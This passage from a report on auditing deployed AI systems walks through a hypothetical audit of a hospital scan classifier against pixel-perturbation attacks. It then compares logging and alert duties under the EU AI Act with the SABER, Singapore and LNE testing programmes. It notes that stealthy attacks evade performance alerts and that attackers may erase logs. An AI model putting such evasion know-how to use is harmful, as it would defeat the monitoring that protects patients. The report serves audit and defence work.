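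| 2. Threat model | An employee of an outside clinic can edit images before sending them but cannot open the hospital's patient records. The attacker can submit 500 trial images, cannot see inside the model and may change no pixel by more than 4/255. |
| 3. Access | The auditor can query the installed copy, read the deployment records and run white-box tests on the provider's servers. |
| 4. Data | The auditor removes duplicates, then randomly selects 773 scans that the system correctly marked as urgent. |
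| 5. Tests | Published black-box attacks, run through the whole system, remove the mark from 31 scans. White-box attacks, run for comparison, remove it from 140. |
| 6. Human oversight | The auditor mixes the 31 scans with unaltered ones in a practice batch. The radiographer reports 12 of them as suspect. |
| 7. Outside components | Another company supplies the resizing software and will not share its plans for updates. The auditor limits the conclusion to the current release. |
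| 8. Judgement | Nineteen attacks succeeded and the criterion allows three, so the evidence contradicts the claim. |
| 9. Report | The hospital receives the counts, the version number, the white-box result as a warning and a list of what nobody tested. |
| 10. Fixes | The provider uses adversarial training to produce version 3.2. In a retest with fresh scans and attacks adapted to the new version, two out of 773 succeed. But version 3.2 misses 6% of ordinary urgent scans, compared with 5% before. |
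| 11. Monitoring | The hospital installs version 3.2. It logs the version, the image as the model received it, the result and the radiographer's response. |
| 12. Reassessment | Eight months later, the supplier updates the resizing software. The auditor repeats the tests of the whole system. |

The retest needed fresh scans because the provider might have tuned version 3.2 to the first set. The new version meets the acceptance criterion, but the hospital could reasonably have refused it. With 2,000 urgent scans a year, the lower accuracy would leave about 20 more not marked urgent. The fix prevents about 22 successful attacks in every 1,000 attempts. If every missed scan does the same harm, the fix is worthwhile only if somebody attacks more than about 900 scans a year.

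A deliberate attack on a particular patient might be worse than an ordinary error, which would lower that figure. Even so, the hospital might do better to keep version 3.1 and have a radiographer look first at everything the outside clinic sends.

### Logs and alerts

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they are in use. A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support this duty. It went out for consultation on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

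The draft requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The logs should also make the system traceable, meaning that a provider or authority can reconstruct enough of the system's behavior to check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor could use the same logs to check which version a hospital was running on a given day.

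The draft defines an event as a change or the absence of an expected change, so a camera picture that freezes when it should be moving could count. Providers have to decide how much traceability the system needs. If an identified danger could cause irreversible harm, they must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its source. For a system that sorts scans, this could mean keeping logs for years, since a tumour it failed to mark as urgent may cause harm long afterwards.

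The draft's contents list has a heading for input data only in the section on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, so a hospital can't assume that the standard will require its provider to log each image as the model received it. Without that image, an investigator may be unable to reproduce an error. Owotogbe and colleagues add that logs need protection against alteration, which matters here because an attacker may try to erase the evidence.

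Logs are mainly useful after an attack, but an alert may let staff stop one. In its summary of Article 15 of the AI Act, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS lists an alert system as one way to demonstrate compliance. This system should detect unusual behaviour and warn people when performance drops.

Performance alerts will miss many stealthy attacks, because altering ten inputs in a million barely changes average performance. The software also often can't measure its own accuracy, because nobody knows the correct answer until a person has checked the case. These alerts are better at revealing a worn sensor or a large campaign of attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues advise staff to investigate an automatic alert before concluding that the system has become less robust.

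### Incident reports

Under the AI Act, the hospital, as deployer, has to monitor the system and tell the provider if it finds a risk. The provider has to collect and analyse information about the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and report serious incidents to the national authorities. For medical devices, the Act leaves most incident reporting to device law.

Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. If a radiographer caught an altered scan before it caused harm, the attack would probably not qualify, even though a report could help other hospitals that use the same product. An auditor should therefore ask the hospital and the provider for their records of near misses as well as their official reports.

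### Which changes call for a new audit?

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at planned intervals and after important changes. Their examples include retraining, a new model version, a different operating environment, a failure in service and the discovery of a new attack. One survey respondent cautioned against reassessing after every minor change, and the researchers agree that the extent of a reassessment should depend on the risk.

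The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A newly published attack would not count, even if it made the earlier test results worthless, because it doesn't change the system. An audit contract should therefore list its own triggers for a new audit.

Some changes require the auditor to repeat only part of the audit. If the provider retrains the model, the auditor can keep the claim and the threat model but has to repeat the attack tests and check ordinary accuracy. If radiographers handle twice as many scans, the earlier figure for how often they notice alterations may no longer hold, even though the software is the same. For a new use, such as sorting CT scans, the auditor would need a new claim and would have to repeat nearly everything.

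### How do public programmes compare?

SABER, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, comes closest to testing attacks under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page says the ability to assess deployed military AI for vulnerability to such attacks is still limited. The programme is therefore building a team of attackers to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. These systems are high-risk only in the loose sense, because the AI Act does not cover military uses.

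Each exercise will last at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The exercises will vary how stealthy the attacks are and how much access the attackers have, from white-box to "hidden-box", so DARPA can measure how much inside knowledge helps. The attackers must consider several sensors, and DARPA will judge the attacks by their effect on both the vehicle and the decisions of the person supervising it. Few academic studies test all of these factors together.

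But SABER does not aim to improve the vehicles' defences, although the attackers will give the defenders feedback. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see detailed results. The work is also recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May.

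Singapore began a testing pilot for civilian products in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that each product had to be in use or intended for use, and contain a language model or a model that handles several kinds of data. An outside organisation had to test the whole application, not just the model. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used such products with 16 testing firms.

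Most of the tests used fixed data specific to the product. For example, SoftServe used historical data to test a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Fixed data are good for measuring everyday errors, but they cannot include attacks that respond to a product's defences. The pilot's rules also excluded checks of whether a company followed proper procedures.

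A permanent version of the pilot has been running since July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) reports that tests take up to three months and end in a published case study or report. Testers can consider harmful prompts among other risks. The scheme does not give regulatory approval. A conventional scan classifier would not be eligible, because it contains neither kind of model that the scheme accepts.

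In France, the testing laboratory LNE certifies how a company develops AI, not the resulting product. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* describes a voluntary certificate that covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance. *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023) lists what the scheme covers, including acceptance criteria agreed with the customer, separate roles for developers and evaluators, robustness evaluation and tests in real operating conditions. Auditors visit the company, return after 12 and 24 months, and do a renewal audit after three years.

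A company could meet these requirements and still sell a product that fails against a simple attack, because LNE's auditors check that the company evaluates robustness but do not set a minimum level for the product. One certified company quoted on LNE's website says the certificate helped reassure potential customers, but those customers should still ask for the product's own test results.

| Step | SABER | Singapore | LNE |
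|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and claim | Chosen military vehicles | Risks chosen for each product | Checks the company's specifications |
| Threat model | Varies knowledge and stealth | Only if attacks are among the chosen risks | General risk analysis |
| Access | Four levels | Outside tester; depth not stated | Site visit and documents |
| Data | Includes tests of poisoned training data | Usually data specific to the product | Checks quality and independence |
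| Tests | Whole vehicles in the field | Whole application | Checks the company's own tests |
| Human oversight | Measures effects on a supervisor's decisions | One of the possible risks | Not stated |
| Outside components | Not stated | Tested as part of the application | Not stated |
| Judgement | Measures the attackers' effectiveness | No regulatory approval | Passes or fails the process |
| Report | DARPA controls publication | Public | Audit report for LNE's certification committee |
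| Fixes | Feedback only | Not stated | Follows up on faults in the process |
| Monitoring | Not stated | Not stated | Checks the company's maintenance process |
| Reassessment | Repeated exercises | Not stated | After one, two and three years |

None of the three programmes is designed to produce a full public audit of a deployed system's resistance to stealthy attacks. In the German trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier, the team published the pass mark and a negative verdict, but they had trained the classifier for the exercise. Companies may have commissioned fuller audits that they keep private.

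It is also unclear how much the verdict would depend on who does the audit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants in the Singapore pilot wanted standards under which two testers would get the same result for the same system, and some wanted accreditation for testing firms. Owotogbe and colleagues propose having several auditors assess the same system so that researchers can compare the auditors' evidence requests, choice of tests and conclusions. Some differences would be legitimate because auditors have to use professional judgement, but their reports should explain them.
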